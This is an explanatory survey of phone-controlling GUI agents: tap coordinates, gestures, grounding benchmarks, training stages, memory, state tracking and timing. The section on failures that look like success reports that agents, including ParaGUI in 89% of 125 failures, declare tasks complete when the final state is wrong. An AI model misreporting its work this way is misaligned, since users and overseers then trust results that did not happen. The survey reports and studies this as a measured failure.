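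Smaller mismatches are harmless. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) divides by 999 instead of 1000, a difference of at most 2.4 pixels on this screen. But a harness that supports several models needs a scale setting for each one. The harness in *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (2026) uses a scale of 1000 for Qwen3.5-plus and 1 for Kimi K2.5. If a newly added model scores surprisingly low, the conversion is a good first thing to check.

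### Gestures beyond the tap

A tap needs only one position, while a swipe needs a start, an end and a duration. *SwipeGen* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes swipes that adjust a control, such as a slider, from swipes that scroll part of the screen. The start and end positions determine a slider's setting, but a list keeps moving after a fast swipe, so speed matters more than the exact end position. A swipe between the same two points can therefore scroll a list much further if it takes 150 milliseconds than if it takes 500.

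Most action sets give the model no control over speed, and hardly any include pinching:

| Action set | Long press | Drag separate from swipe | Swipe duration | Pinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *MobileGym* (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Ferret-UI Lite* (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *AgentCPM-GUI* (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
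| *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* | No | No | No | No |

Ferret-UI Lite's swipe is especially rigid because the model sets only the direction, while the start, end and speed are fixed. This works for scrolling a news feed, but not for scrolling a row of icons halfway down the page.

Separating drags from swipes matters because phones respond to them differently. On a home screen, a quick swipe turns the page, while holding an icon and then dragging moves the icon. UI-Venus-1.5's drag holds the starting point for a few seconds before moving. MobileGym gives momentum to swipes but not to drags. *Imagine to Act* merges scrolling and dragging into one swipe action, so its model can't specify which one to perform.

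Pinching needs two fingers, and most harnesses send only one touch at a time. An agent may still be able to zoom in on a map with a double tap or, if the app has one, a plus button. *PrecogUI* (2026) adds pinching, rotation, and gestures with three or four fingers by sending several synchronised touches. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) does not support multi-touch yet but leaves room for it in its action format.

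Sliders require much more precision than buttons. If a volume slider is 800 pixels wide and runs from 0 to 100%, each percentage point covers 8 pixels, or about 7.4 units on the 0-to-1000 scale. To set it to exactly 40%, the agent has to release within about 4 units of the right position, compared with 58 for the button.

Date and time wheels add another difficulty because they keep turning after a swipe. If the calendar uses a wheel that shows 3 o'clock, the agent has to move it three places for Mom's party at 6, and a fast swipe may overshoot. An agent that can drag slowly can move the wheel a little at a time and check the time shown. BlueLM-GUI's wheel action sets the value in one call, without a gesture.

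Agents rarely press the keys of the on-screen keyboard because most harnesses enter text directly, but the keyboard still opens and can cover nearly half the screen, including the Save button. The agent then has to close it, usually with Back. If it presses Back once too often, it may leave the form and lose the entry.

Some gestures have no visible sign on the screen. *GhostUI* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used automated probing of real apps to collect features that appear only after a swipe, a long press or a double tap. People learn these gestures by accident or from a friend, but a model that uses only the screenshot has to guess the gesture or reuse one learned from a similar app.

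### Tests of swipes, drags and sliders

Wang and colleagues tested models on 382 swipes from 16 newly released apps. From a screenshot and an instruction, each model had to give the swipe's start, end, direction and duration. The test was lenient about position and allowed the start and end to each be off by 220 units on a 0-to-1000 scale, more than a fifth of the screen. However, a scrolling swipe had to start inside the right area.

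Seven existing models with 2 to 3 billion parameters got between 18.9% and 52.1% right. Wang and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 927 swipes and 579 taps, which raised its score from 24.9% to 61.3%. The same software generated both the training and test swipes, so the trained model had an advantage. The test also compares each answer with a recorded swipe, though a different swipe might have worked just as well.

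In 69% of the remaining errors, the swipe was in the wrong area; in another 25% the distance was wrong, and in only 6% the direction was wrong. The benchmark in *SecAgent* (2026) checks only a swipe's direction, so it would probably count most of these failures as correct.

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose an exact setting, such as a particular slider value, date or colour. For each of its 2,209 screenshots, 698 of them from phones, the model has to predict where the gesture should end. The best model, UGround-7B, reached the exact setting in 22.8% of cases on average across phones, desktops and websites. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 14.9 percentage points when a second model gave it a hint about the target's location, so much of its difficulty was in finding the target. These models are now old, and newer ones should do better.

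More recent results for computer-use agents suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests individual controls and averages the results over many models. Several of the hardest controls have close relatives on phones:

| Control | Agents' success rate | Steps a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Date and time range picker | 48.9% | 10.5 |
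| Two-dimensional colour picker | 55.7% | 2.9 |
| Dragging items between lists | 56.9% | 1.7 |

The date picker takes people many steps too, but the slider takes them only about two, and agents still fail at it most of the time. The best model presumably does better than these averages.

Models also struggle with drags on drawing surfaces. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) includes 60 single-drag tasks in Scratch, a programming tool in which users snap coloured blocks together. GPT-5 solved 51.7% of them with three attempts at each. Giving models the correct starting point helped, but they still often let go in the wrong place.

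Part of the reason is a lack of training examples. In the five datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, swipes make up between 2% and 21% of the actions. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) cites a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 5% of drag tasks as drags and completed 2.6%, and training on drags closed much of the gap. Training may not be enough for gestures like drawing a curve or turning a dial, though. *ShowUI-π* (2025) argues that these need a continuous path that the model adjusts as the screen changes, which an action with only a start and an end can't express.

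### Finding things on the screen

Models are much better at simply finding the right element. Grounding tests usually give the model a screenshot and an instruction, and count the answer as correct if the point falls inside the target's box. Some of the best recent results are:

| What the model has to find | Test | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on phone screens | ScreenSpot-v2 | GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 98.3% |
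| Icons on phone screens | ScreenSpot-v2 | GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 94.8% |
| Elements on phones, desktops and websites | VenusBench-GD | UI-Venus-2-27B | 80.1% |
| Elements in professional desktop software | ScreenSpot-Pro | Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 76.6% |

The first two results come from *GUI-Lens* (2026), in which a general model finds the rough area and then looks again at a crop of it. Cropping gives the model more room for error. If the crop is the lower half of the 2400-pixel-tall screen, the button from earlier allows a vertical error of about 53 units instead of 26. The harness then has to add the crop's position back, so (500, 500) in that crop becomes pixel (540, 1800) on the phone.

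Phone buttons are easier targets than the tiny controls in desktop software. The 126-pixel button covers about 0.6% of the phone's screen. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports results by target size, and targets in its smallest group each cover at most 0.01% of the screenshot, or a square 16 pixels wide on this phone. Increasing the model's size from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 13.9 points for those tiny targets and 4.6 points for targets above 0.1%. A small model therefore loses less accuracy on a phone than in professional desktop software.

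VenusBench-GD is harder partly because some of its instructions require reasoning, and others refer to something that isn't on the screen. A model should refuse those, because a phone-use agent that always returns a position will press something even when the button it needs is missing. General models are close behind specialised ones on this benchmark. According to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, Qwen 3.7 Plus scores 75.2% and Kimi K2.6 scores 73.1%.

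There is much less evidence on maps, charts, canvases and games. ScreenSpot-v2 scores text and icons separately but has no separate score for any of these four. *DragOn* (2026) notes that grounding tests consist almost entirely of clicks, while benchmark tasks in the map app OsmAnd require drags to place markers and edit tracks. A model could therefore score very well on grounding tests and still be unable to move a map marker.

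For charts, an earlier *FineState-Bench* paper (2025) gives a single example, in which GPT-4o, now an old model, chose a point on a line graph that was off by 29% of the picture's width. For canvases, besides the Scratch results, Jiang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.274 out of 1 in the desktop animation program OpenToonz, even with an illustrated guide. That score covers whole tasks, so it reflects planning errors as well as misplaced clicks.

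CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, are a rough substitute for testing agents on game-like pictures. They can involve rotating an object, sliding a piece into place or pressing symbols in order. UI-Venus-2-27B solved 79.9% of one set of 219, compared with 53.0% for Qwen3.6-27B, the model it started from. It scored only 48.6% on a set that requires imagining objects from other angles. It had trained on 70 types of artificial CAPTCHA, so the first score may reflect practice more than a general ability to understand pictures. These still puzzles also don't test the time pressure that games add.

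### How a model learns to tap

Specialised screenshot models usually start from a general multimodal model. Developers first train it to imitate recorded actions, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and is rewarded for the ones that work. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, which starts from Qwen3-VL and goes through four stages.

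In the first stage, it trains on 10 billion tokens from more than 30 datasets. About a quarter of these teach grounding, and most of the rest cover screen descriptions, questions about screens and recorded tasks. Many of the recordings were poor, so Ant Group had a larger model score them from 0 to 10. Ant Group then kept those that scored 7 or more, rewrote the instructions for those in the middle, and rebuilt or discarded the rest. The share of good recordings rose from 69.7% to 89.7%. Agents also worked through new tasks on cloud-hosted devices, which added more than 30,000 checked runs.

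The second stage is reinforcement learning on stored screenshots. For grounding, the model gets one reward for writing its answer in the right format and another if the point falls inside the target's box. If the target isn't in the screenshot, the correct answer is [-1, -1]. For tasks with several steps, Ant Group rewards the model for choosing the right type of action and then for getting its details right, with partial credit for a close position.

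During this stage of training, success on individual steps kept rising, but success on whole tasks peaked and then fell. A model can get better at matching recorded actions without getting better at completing tasks, because in a real task its mistakes lead to screens that the recordings don't include.

In the third stage, the model therefore carries out whole tasks on live devices, including Android devices and web browsers. The system checks the result through the device's software where possible, and otherwise asks another model to judge the final screenshot. Leaving out a penalty for unreadable actions and a constant, the reward for a successful attempt is:

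$$R = \eta^{(T - T_{\min})/T_{\min}}$$

Here *T* is the number of steps taken, *T*<sub>min</sub> is the number in the shortest successful attempt, and η is at most 1. If η were 0.9, a 20-step attempt would earn 90% of the reward for a 10-step one.

The model tries each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same value, so a pointless tap in the successful attempt is reinforced along with the useful ones. Such errors should mostly even out over many attempts.

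The fourth stage combines the parameters of three separate models, for grounding, phones and websites, into one model. This lowered the 30-billion-parameter version's score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 1.4 points but raised its score on AndroidWorld by 2.1.

UI-Venus-2 followed in September 2026. It covers more than 170 phone apps and adds artificial web pages for grounding practice. Software generates these pages, so the exact position of every button is already known and nobody has to label it. Ant Group also replaced model merging with a stage in which the specialised models act as teachers and score the final model's own attempts. If the final model chooses the right type of action but the wrong position, the training concentrates on the action.

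Specialised training still helps, but it adds less than it did at the start of the year:

| Model | VenusBench-GD | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| UI-Venus-1.5, built on it | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| UI-Venus-2, built on it | 80.1% | 74.1% |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the gain fell from 15.9 points to 8.9. One likely reason is that general models now learn much of this in ordinary training. Higher scores also leave less room for improvement. If this continues, developers may need specialised models mainly for low cost and for running on the phone itself.

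### A robot finger and a picture

*See-Control* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) takes screenshot control about as far as it can go. Its agent sees the screen through mirroring and presses a real phone with a robot arm, with no access to screen text, system commands or a developer connection. In principle, this works on any phone, including an iPhone.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, with two other tools to locate items on the screen. Text recognition finds words, and a separate image model draws numbered boxes around possible icons. GPT-4o picks a word or a number, and the software converts the centre of that box into a position for the arm. The arm can tap, or swipe over a quarter, a third or half of the screen. Back is a swipe from the left edge, and Exit is a swipe from the bottom.

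To type, the software finds the first two keys in a row and calculates where the others are from the distance between them. If Q is at pixel 54 and W is at 162, the keys are 108 pixels apart, so P, the tenth key, is at 54 + 9 × 108 = 1026. The software only has to do this once for each phone.

The 155 test tasks include 140 in a single app. Zhao and colleagues separated those that need typing, Back or Exit, because these take a single command on a connected Android phone but are harder for the arm:

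| Difficulty | Taps and swipes only | With typing, Back or Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 11 of 13 | 23 of 32 |
| Medium | 5 of 13 | 18 of 35 |
| Hard | 1 of 11 | 3 of 36 |
| **All** | **17 of 37 (46%)** | **44 of 103 (43%)** |

The agent also completed 2 of the 15 tasks that span several apps. The two columns are close overall, so the physical typing doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures to the agent's understanding of the screen. For example, users may open settings by tapping a gear in one app and their profile photo in another. A newer model would probably do much better with the same arm, though nobody has published that comparison.

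The arm has one finger, so it can't pinch, and Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks that one finger can do. It also gets a clean digital picture from the mirroring software, while a household robot looking at a phone on a table would have to cope with glare and an angled view. *GlassGround* (2026) comes closer to that problem by testing grounding on physical screens seen through wearable cameras.

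Zhao and colleagues also present the arm as better for privacy, because it needs no special access to the phone. But the agent still sends pictures of the screen to GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers.

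## Keeping track of what the screen does not show

An agent can read a screenshot correctly, touch the right spot, and still do the wrong thing, because the screenshot shows only part of the phone's state. The state is everything about the phone and its apps that affects what an action will do.

| Where the state is | Examples | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The price, the selected date | Look at the screenshot |
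| Hidden in the app | A filter left on, an item already in the cart, an unsaved draft | Open the screen that shows it |
| On a company's server | Whether the restaurant accepted the order | Reload the page or wait for confirmation |

Suppose someone asks for the cheapest noodles nearby, and the delivery app still has last week's "free delivery only" filter on. The agent scrolls through the results and picks the lowest price. Each step is reasonable, but the agent misses the cheapest shop because the filter hid it.

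Some state could belong in either of the last two rows. One shop's app may store the cart on the phone, while another stores it on a server, where the user can also change it from a laptop. Server state is harder to track because it can change while the agent is doing nothing.

### One screenshot, two right actions

A user asks for one bag of coffee. The agent adds it to the cart, but the connection drops and the harness restarts the task with an empty history. The agent returns to the product page, which doesn't show the cart's contents, so the screenshot is identical to the one from the first attempt.

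| Already in the cart | Agent taps "Add to cart" | Agent opens the cart first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One bag (correct) | Goes back and adds one bag (correct, with two extra steps) |
| One bag | Two bags (wrong) | Goes to checkout with one bag (correct) |

Researchers call this partial observability. If *s* is the state and *O*(*s*) is the screenshot it produces, then here

$$O(\text{empty cart}) = O(\text{one bag in cart})$$

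A model that sees only this screenshot can't determine which case it is in, however accurately it reads the image. It needs a record of its earlier actions or a look at another screen. The page's structured text may not help either. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' work, treats both the pixels and that text as observations, separate from the hidden state behind them.

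Opening the cart is quick, but an app can have dozens of hidden settings, and an agent can't check them all before every tap. It therefore needs some memory of what it has seen and done.

### Keeping past screenshots

The simplest form of memory is to keep a few old screenshots in the model's input. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied how many old screenshots Qwen3.8 Flash Next received on 55 desktop tasks, with three runs per setting. In every setting, the model also had a full text record of its earlier steps.

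| Screenshots, including the current one | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 84.9 |
| 4, 5 or 10 | about 82.5 |

The best number of screenshots varied between runs, so the peak at three may be chance. But adding more clearly stops helping at some point. Across eight models, going from five to ten screenshots changed the average score by between −0.9 and +1.9 points.

By contrast, the older *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) reports that GUI-Owl-7B improved steadily on a desktop benchmark as it received more past screenshots, because it could compare consecutive screens to see what had changed. Weaker models may need more screenshots, or the text record may already have given the newer model most of this information. The MobileWorld team also found that the number of past screenshots can strongly affect performance and that the effect differs between models, so a harness developer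 has to test it for each one.

Which screenshots the harness keeps may also matter. With five screenshots, Qwen scored 85.4 when two came from eight and nine steps earlier, compared with 82.6 when all five were the most recent. The runs varied by a couple of points, so the difference is only suggestive.

Past screenshots get expensive because the harness usually sends them again at every step. Over a 28-step task, a model that sees only the current screen processes 28 screenshots. Sending the latest three each time raises the total to 81, and sending all of them raises it to 406. Providers often charge less for repeated input, but most harnesses still set a limit. The harness in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) keeps screenshots for the latest five steps and short descriptions for the five before those, so by step 28 the agent has no record of the first 18 steps.

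### Writing things down

Storing past steps as text takes less compute than storing them as screenshots, and it seems to work better. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, vivo AI Lab made three separate comparisons on phones. Going from one screenshot to five raised the success rate by 1.1 percentage points. Adding written summaries of earlier steps raised it by 2.8 points, and adding the model's full reasoning and actions to the summaries raised it by 2.7. The lab's explanation is that screenshots rarely show how far a task has progressed or what the agent has already tried.

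The lab's starting model also found the right element on phone, desktop and web screens about 94% of the time, yet completed only 36.6% of its phone tasks. Training on recorded tasks raised that to 64.1% but barely changed its ability to find elements. Finding elements therefore wasn't the main problem, though part of the gain probably came from learning to use the available actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the opposite change, using one screenshot and replacing the full text history with brief descriptions of past actions. All eight models did worse, by 7 to 24 points. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best on average, lost 11 points.

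Memory has the largest effect on tasks that require the agent to carry information between steps or apps. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 phone tasks, 115 of which are of this kind. In one, the agent has to find an apartment's details, look up a company's address, work out the commute and write up the result in a notes app. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) tests ways to improve memory on 40 of the benchmark's tasks.

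| Agent | Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | Remove its memory component | 40 | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| M3A | Keep the whole conversation | 128 | 32.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Add note-taking actions | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Add notes, compressed history and step descriptions | 40 | 5.0% | 40.0% |

These effects are very large, even for samples of 40 tasks. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may lose less without special memory features.

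The content of the notes also matters. The small on-device agent built by Dong and colleagues completed 37.7% of AndroidWorld's easy tasks with a running record of the state, but only 21.3% with a list of recent actions of about the same length. A list might include "tapped Filter", and the model then has to work out whether the filter is on or off.

Elaborate memory systems can use far more tokens and time without a clear gain in tasks completed. Agent-S2, which also stores lessons from earlier attempts, used about 41,800 tokens and 27.5 seconds per step, compared with 13,000 tokens and 5.3 seconds for M3A. It completed fewer tasks than M3A on the first attempt (27.3% against 32.8%) and about as many within three attempts (49.2% against 47.7%). When Liu and colleagues limited the tokens available per task, Agent-S2 completed no tasks.

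Notes can also be wrong. If the agent writes "coffee added" after a tap that didn't register, it will go to checkout with an empty cart.

### A map of the app

Notes cover one attempt, but a map of an app's screens can help with every later task. To build their illustrated guides to desktop programs, Jiang and colleagues first extracted instructions and pictures from the official manual. A planning agent then divided the program's main window into eight regions, and a separate agent explored each one, taking screenshots and writing notes. Another agent reviewed failed attempts to find parts of the program that the guide explained badly.

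Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.303 out of 1 without a guide, 0.363 with one based on the manual, and 0.456 after the exploration. Phone apps rarely come with a detailed manual, so most of the guide would have to come from exploration.

vivo AI Lab already maps phone apps in a similar way. An agent explores each app, a model arranges what it finds into a tree of functions, and people remove duplicates. The tree also marks where two routes lead to the same page. The lab uses these maps to create training tasks and measure coverage, but an agent could use one to find its way around.

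A map of the app shows where the cart is, but not what is in it. It also goes out of date when the app changes, and it helps only if the agent consults it. When Jiang and colleagues let their agent open the guide's files directly instead of through a special tool, it stopped consulting them within the first 2% of the run, and most of the benefit of the pictures disappeared.

### How length compounds error

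The calculation for the eleven touches of Mom's party gives worse odds for longer tasks. At 95% accuracy per step, with independent mistakes and no recovery, the chances of success at the average lengths that Kong and colleagues measured for AndroidWorld (14.3 steps) and MobileWorld (27.8 steps) are:

$$0.95^{14.3} \approx 0.48, \qquad 0.95^{27.8} \approx 0.24$$

To complete 90% of tasks of MobileWorld's average length, the agent would need to get 99.6% of its steps right.

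This model is rough, mainly because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that fixed half its mistakes in time would cut its effective error rate to 2.5% per step, and its chance of completing the longer tasks would double to about 49%. Recovery seems to explain much of the recent progress. On MobileWorld, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 15.5 points higher than Opus 4.6, and Kimi K2.6 scored 9.3 points higher than K2.5. MobileWorld reports that the largest source of improvement in both cases was breaking out of loops.

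Errors also cluster because an agent can repeat the same mistake, such as tapping an unresponsive button thirty times. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) attributes these loops to training data with few examples of failure, which leaves models without practice at trying something else.

Using the average task length also makes the estimate too low. If half the tasks took 5 steps and half took 23.6, the average would still be 14.3, but the agent would complete 54% of the tasks.

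### Files and facts across three devices

State is even harder to track when a task involves several devices. *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an Android phone, a Windows computer and an Ubuntu computer. It started with 118 single tasks, such as copying a file, each with defined inputs and outputs. Software combined these tasks by using one task's output as another's input, and added a file transfer when the next step was on a different device.

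The final set has 150 combined tasks. At each step, a planning model sees all three screens and chooses a device and an action, and a second model finds the position to press. A checker inspects the resulting files and settings, and every subtask must pass. These are the results for HOLO2, the best of six models at finding positions, with two different planners:

| Type of task | Qwen3-VL-Plus as planner | Kimi K2.6 as planner |
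|---|---|---|
| Single tasks (118) | 42.4% | 48.3% |
| Linked subtasks on one device (50) | 16% | 22% |
| Separate subtasks on several devices (50) | 6% | 10% |
| Linked subtasks on several devices (50) | 2% | 2% |
| **All combined tasks (150)** | **8.0%** | **11.3%** |

The 2% is one task out of 50. None of the strongest commercial models were tested, so the overall scores are a poor guide to what is now possible, but the drop from single to linked tasks is large.

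The agent's successes also cluster in some tasks. With the Qwen planner, it completed 19% of all subtasks, and a combined task has about three. If subtasks succeeded independently, the agent would complete about 0.7% of combined tasks (0.19³), but it completed 8%. Longer tasks were still harder, and success on single-device tasks fell to nearly zero with four or more subtasks.

Chen and colleagues attribute the cross-device failures partly to the difficulty of inferring one device's state from a record of actions on another. In one run, the agent opened Chrome on the Ubuntu computer, did nothing more there, and then looked for a file on the phone as if it had transferred it.

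The harness may have contributed to this mistake. Its history lists the planner's intention at each step and any harness error messages, but not the result. The planner is also instructed not to repeat completed steps, and it can mistake an entry like "I need to upload the file" for evidence that the file was uploaded. Recording what changed after each action might prevent some of these failures, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

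### Checking after each action

Some harnesses check what changed after an action. In *EchoPath* (2026), a desktop system, a model compares screenshots from before and after an action and decides whether the action succeeded, made progress, is still pending or is blocked. For text edits, the model also looks for stray characters and signs of unsaved changes.

Checking each action separately can require a second model call at every step. *Coati* (2026), a phone system, avoids this in its faster mode by checking the previous action in the same request that chooses the next one. It also stops the agent when an action keeps failing on the same target, and runs a final check when the agent reports that it has finished.

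Checks can raise false alarms, which add up in the same way as errors. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 28-step task is

$$1 - 0.98^{28} \approx 0.43$$

If the harness checks only two steps, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 4%. *Screenshots Are Not State* therefore recommends checking only the actions that commit a change, such as saving or sending. Limiting the checks makes sense if a false alarm stops the task, but it matters less if the agent only looks at the screen again. The harness also has to identify which actions commit a change, which is difficult in apps that save every keystroke.

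### Failures that look like success

A check based on screenshots can't catch an error that doesn't appear on the screen. Suppose an agent changes the user's delivery address and taps Save. The app returns to the account page and displays the new address, but the server then rejects the postcode and keeps the old address, so the next parcel goes there.

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examines 125 failures by ParaGUI, a system that splits tasks between several screen agents. In 111 of them (89%), the system reported success despite a wrong final state. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of its allowance. Mistakes by individual screen agents caused 53% of these 111 failures, and bad planning or badly combined results caused another 30%.

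*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes the same habit, with agents making a plausible series of clicks and declaring success without checking that the file was saved. An agent could check better by closing the form, reloading the page and reading the saved value. This takes a few more steps, and the page may still show an old copy stored on the phone, but it is much stronger evidence than a screen that looks right.

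### When trying again does harm

Retrying is usually a good response to a failed tap, but it can be harmful when the action sends a message or spends money. Suppose the agent taps Pay and the app displays "Connection lost". The screenshot is the same whether the payment failed or went through before the connection dropped.

If the payment went through in 30% of such cases, an agent that always retried could charge those users twice, while one that never retried would leave the other 70% without their order. The agent should first look for the order in the app's history, then ask the user if it's still unclear whether the payment went through.

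Payment APIs often avoid double charges by attaching a unique number to each order, so the server ignores a repeated request. An agent tapping Pay can't add that number itself and has to rely on the app to do it.

A confirmation before the first tap also helps, because a later check can't unsend a message. On vivo AI Lab's main benchmark, an agent that completes a task still fails if it doesn't consult the user before a decision about money or private data. Nearly 40% of the tasks require the agent to stop and ask.

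## Screens that move, interrupt and get redesigned

Even a screenshot that shows everything a task needs may be out of date by the time the agent taps. During a task, pages load, messages appear for a few seconds, videos play, permission pop-ups open, and feeds reorder. These changes cause trouble mainly because models are slow to respond. Between tasks, an app may update, its maker may try a new layout on some users, or the phone's owner may switch to larger text or another language. These changes cause problems for agents that rely on what they learned from the old screen.

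### Between the picture and the tap

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measured gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds between screenshot and action on Android. Over the eleven touches for Mom's party, those gaps add up to between 46 seconds and nearly three minutes in which the agent can't detect changes on the screen.

For a worked example, take 5.3 seconds, the response time that Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured for Qwen3.8-27B. Suppose the agent wants the second noodle shop in a delivery app's list, where each row is 300 pixels tall:

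| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness takes a screenshot, with the second shop 900 pixels from the top |
| 2 s | An advert loads above the list and pushes every shop down by 300 pixels |
| 5.3 s | The tap lands 900 pixels from the top, where the first shop now is |

The agent opens the wrong shop, although it read the picture correctly and aimed well. Much slower movement can cause a miss too. The 126-pixel button from earlier allows an error of 63 pixels, so the tap misses if the button drifts faster than

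$$\frac{63}{5.3} \approx 12 \text{ pixels per second}$$

At that speed, the button would take more than three minutes to travel the length of the screen.

Chen and Wang distinguish four kinds of timing failure, which need different fixes:

| Failure | Example on a phone | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | "Postcode rejected" appears and vanishes between two screenshots | Watching the screen continuously |
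| Stale | The advert has moved the list, but the agent uses the old picture | Checking the latest picture before tapping |
| Invalidated | The list reorders after the agent commits to the tap | Delivering the tap faster |
| Late | A notification disappears before the tap arrives | Responding faster |

They tested this with small purpose-built tasks, running each condition 100 times. Qwen3.8-27B always clicked a notification when the screen waited for it. When the notification disappeared after four seconds, it never did. In other tasks the model had to click a moving balloon or type a login code that expired, and Chen and Wang compared three ways of dealing with the change:

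| What changes while the model thinks | Act as planned | Run the model again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again takes up to 6.1 more seconds, so it helps only if the screen then stays still. When the screen moved at 2 pixels per second, rerunning the model turned success into failure. Updating the position takes about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang designed these updates for their particular tasks. A general agent would first have to work out which part of its plan was out of date, and a new position doesn't help if the change calls for a different action.

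Su and colleagues tried a more general fix on desktop and web tasks. A small second model monitors the screen and can interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an outdated click, or resume the agent once a page has stopped changing. In one game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to choose the cyan square, and the coloured squares rotated in that time. The second model cancelled the click, which would have hit the orange square.

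On ordinary desktop tasks, the watcher cut the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%. Most of the stale steps were probably harmless, since the watcher cancelled only 0.03 actions per task. On 49 web tasks with changing content, such as live dashboards and games, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with a large model but didn't improve with a smaller one. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so even the larger gain is uncertain. The watcher also can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can choose an action.

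An agent can also take a screenshot too early. After each action, the harness usually waits a fixed time before the next screenshot, and Su and colleagues found waits of 0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts for one desktop benchmark. If the wait is too short, the agent sees the old page, concludes that its tap failed, and taps again, which can add the same item to a shopping cart twice. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, deliberately recreates this kind of double action. Waiting longer is safer, but two extra seconds per step add nearly a minute to a 28-step task.

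### Sound and video

Some tasks depend on information that a single screenshot can't capture. For *OmniGUI*, Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, recorded people completing 709 tasks in 29 Android apps. At each of the 2,579 steps, a model gets a screenshot plus the video and sound since the previous action. It also gets the correct list of earlier actions, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next.

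In about a third of the tasks, at least one step depends on sound or movement, such as tapping Share when a video's narrator pauses. In the other tasks, the sound and video are either helpful but not essential, or irrelevant. Annotators decided this by looking at the screenshot alone first, then considering the sound and video.

| Model | Right type of action | Exact action | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
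| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0% | 63.6% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 61.3% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7% | 44.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.5% | 37.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.1% | 32.3% | 5.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 39.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 32.8% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 17.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score for exact actions is 66.4% in the paper's text but 63.6% in its results tables. The last column counts a model as failing unless every action matches the recording, even if it took another valid route. Several of these models are now old.

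Henry and colleagues then took away the sound and video for three of the models. These are the shares of exact actions:

| Model | Sound or video essential: with | Without | Sound and video irrelevant: with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.9% | 48.9% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 28.2% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.4% | 25.6% | 34.4% | 38.5% |

Video mattered more than sound. On tasks where video and sound were essential, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 7.9 points without video and 2.0 points without sound. With neither, it completed 17.2% of these tasks, down from 33.2%. Screenshots alone supposedly aren't enough for these tasks, but a model can sometimes guess the right moment to act.

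The two weaker models did worse when they received irrelevant sound and video, so a harness for such models should probably include sound and video only when the task requires them. Spoken instructions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's exact-action score by about five points when the model also had to listen to relevant sounds from the phone, but hardly at all when the phone's sounds were irrelevant.

In the narrator task, Gemini 3 Pro correctly waited while the narrator talked, but then kept waiting through the pause. OmniGUI doesn't penalise slow answers, because it works from recordings. On a live phone, a model that took five seconds to detect the pause would still have missed it.

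### Pop-ups, crashes and permission requests

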